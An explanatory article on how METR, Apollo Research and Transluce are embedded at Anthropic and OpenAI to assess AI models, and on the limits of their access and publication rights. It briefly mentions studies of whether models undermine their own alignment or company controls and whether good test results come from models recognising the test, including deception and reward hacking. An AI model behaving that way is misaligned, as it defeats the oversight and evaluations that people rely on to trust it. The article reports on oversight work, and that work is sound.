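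Anthropic gave METR the deepest access so far, announcing it in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to these researchers as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

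METR had been working at Anthropic since August to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about 15 interviews. METR found that Anthropic's capability scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when it included other developers' models. One possible reason is that other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR also offered another explanation, so even with this much access, it did not establish how much benchmark tuning distorts comparisons between companies.

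METR's access let it disagree publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. No scoreboard could have shown this, because METR's judgment depended partly on private data.

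Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one in its October announcement. METR was free to share its main conclusions and say which ones depended on missing evidence.

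OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or OpenAI's controls, and whether training encourages this.

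Transluce's assignment is more relevant to safety scores. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can read models' raw reasoning and transcripts from earlier training and testing, so they may be able to tell whether a good result comes from better behaviour or from the model recognising the test.

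The conditions in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* limit what the public will learn. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. But it hopes to do a fuller assessment in 2027, which will need OpenAI's agreement.

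OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz was glad that the company had voluntarily invited credible assessors, but agreed that it had not kept Altman's promise.

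The approved list is a particular problem for judging culture. An assessor most needs to hear from employees who think managers ignore safety concerns, and those employees may be reluctant to talk if the company will know about it.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible when criminals could exploit the weakness. But a report that describes only the repaired model would hide how the problem arose and how long it lasted, so assessors should publish the results from both before and after the fix.

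Regular assessments would also make it harder to prepare a special version of a model for the test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies rather than individual models, and METR designed the exercise to run periodically instead of before each launch. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models but again decided which private information it could publish.

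All of these arrangements are voluntary, so a company with something to hide can decline to take part. But an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires the largest developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the audits could have the same weakness as the old system in Gujarat. That system also seemed strict, because it required certified auditors and banned using the same audit firm for more than three years in a row.
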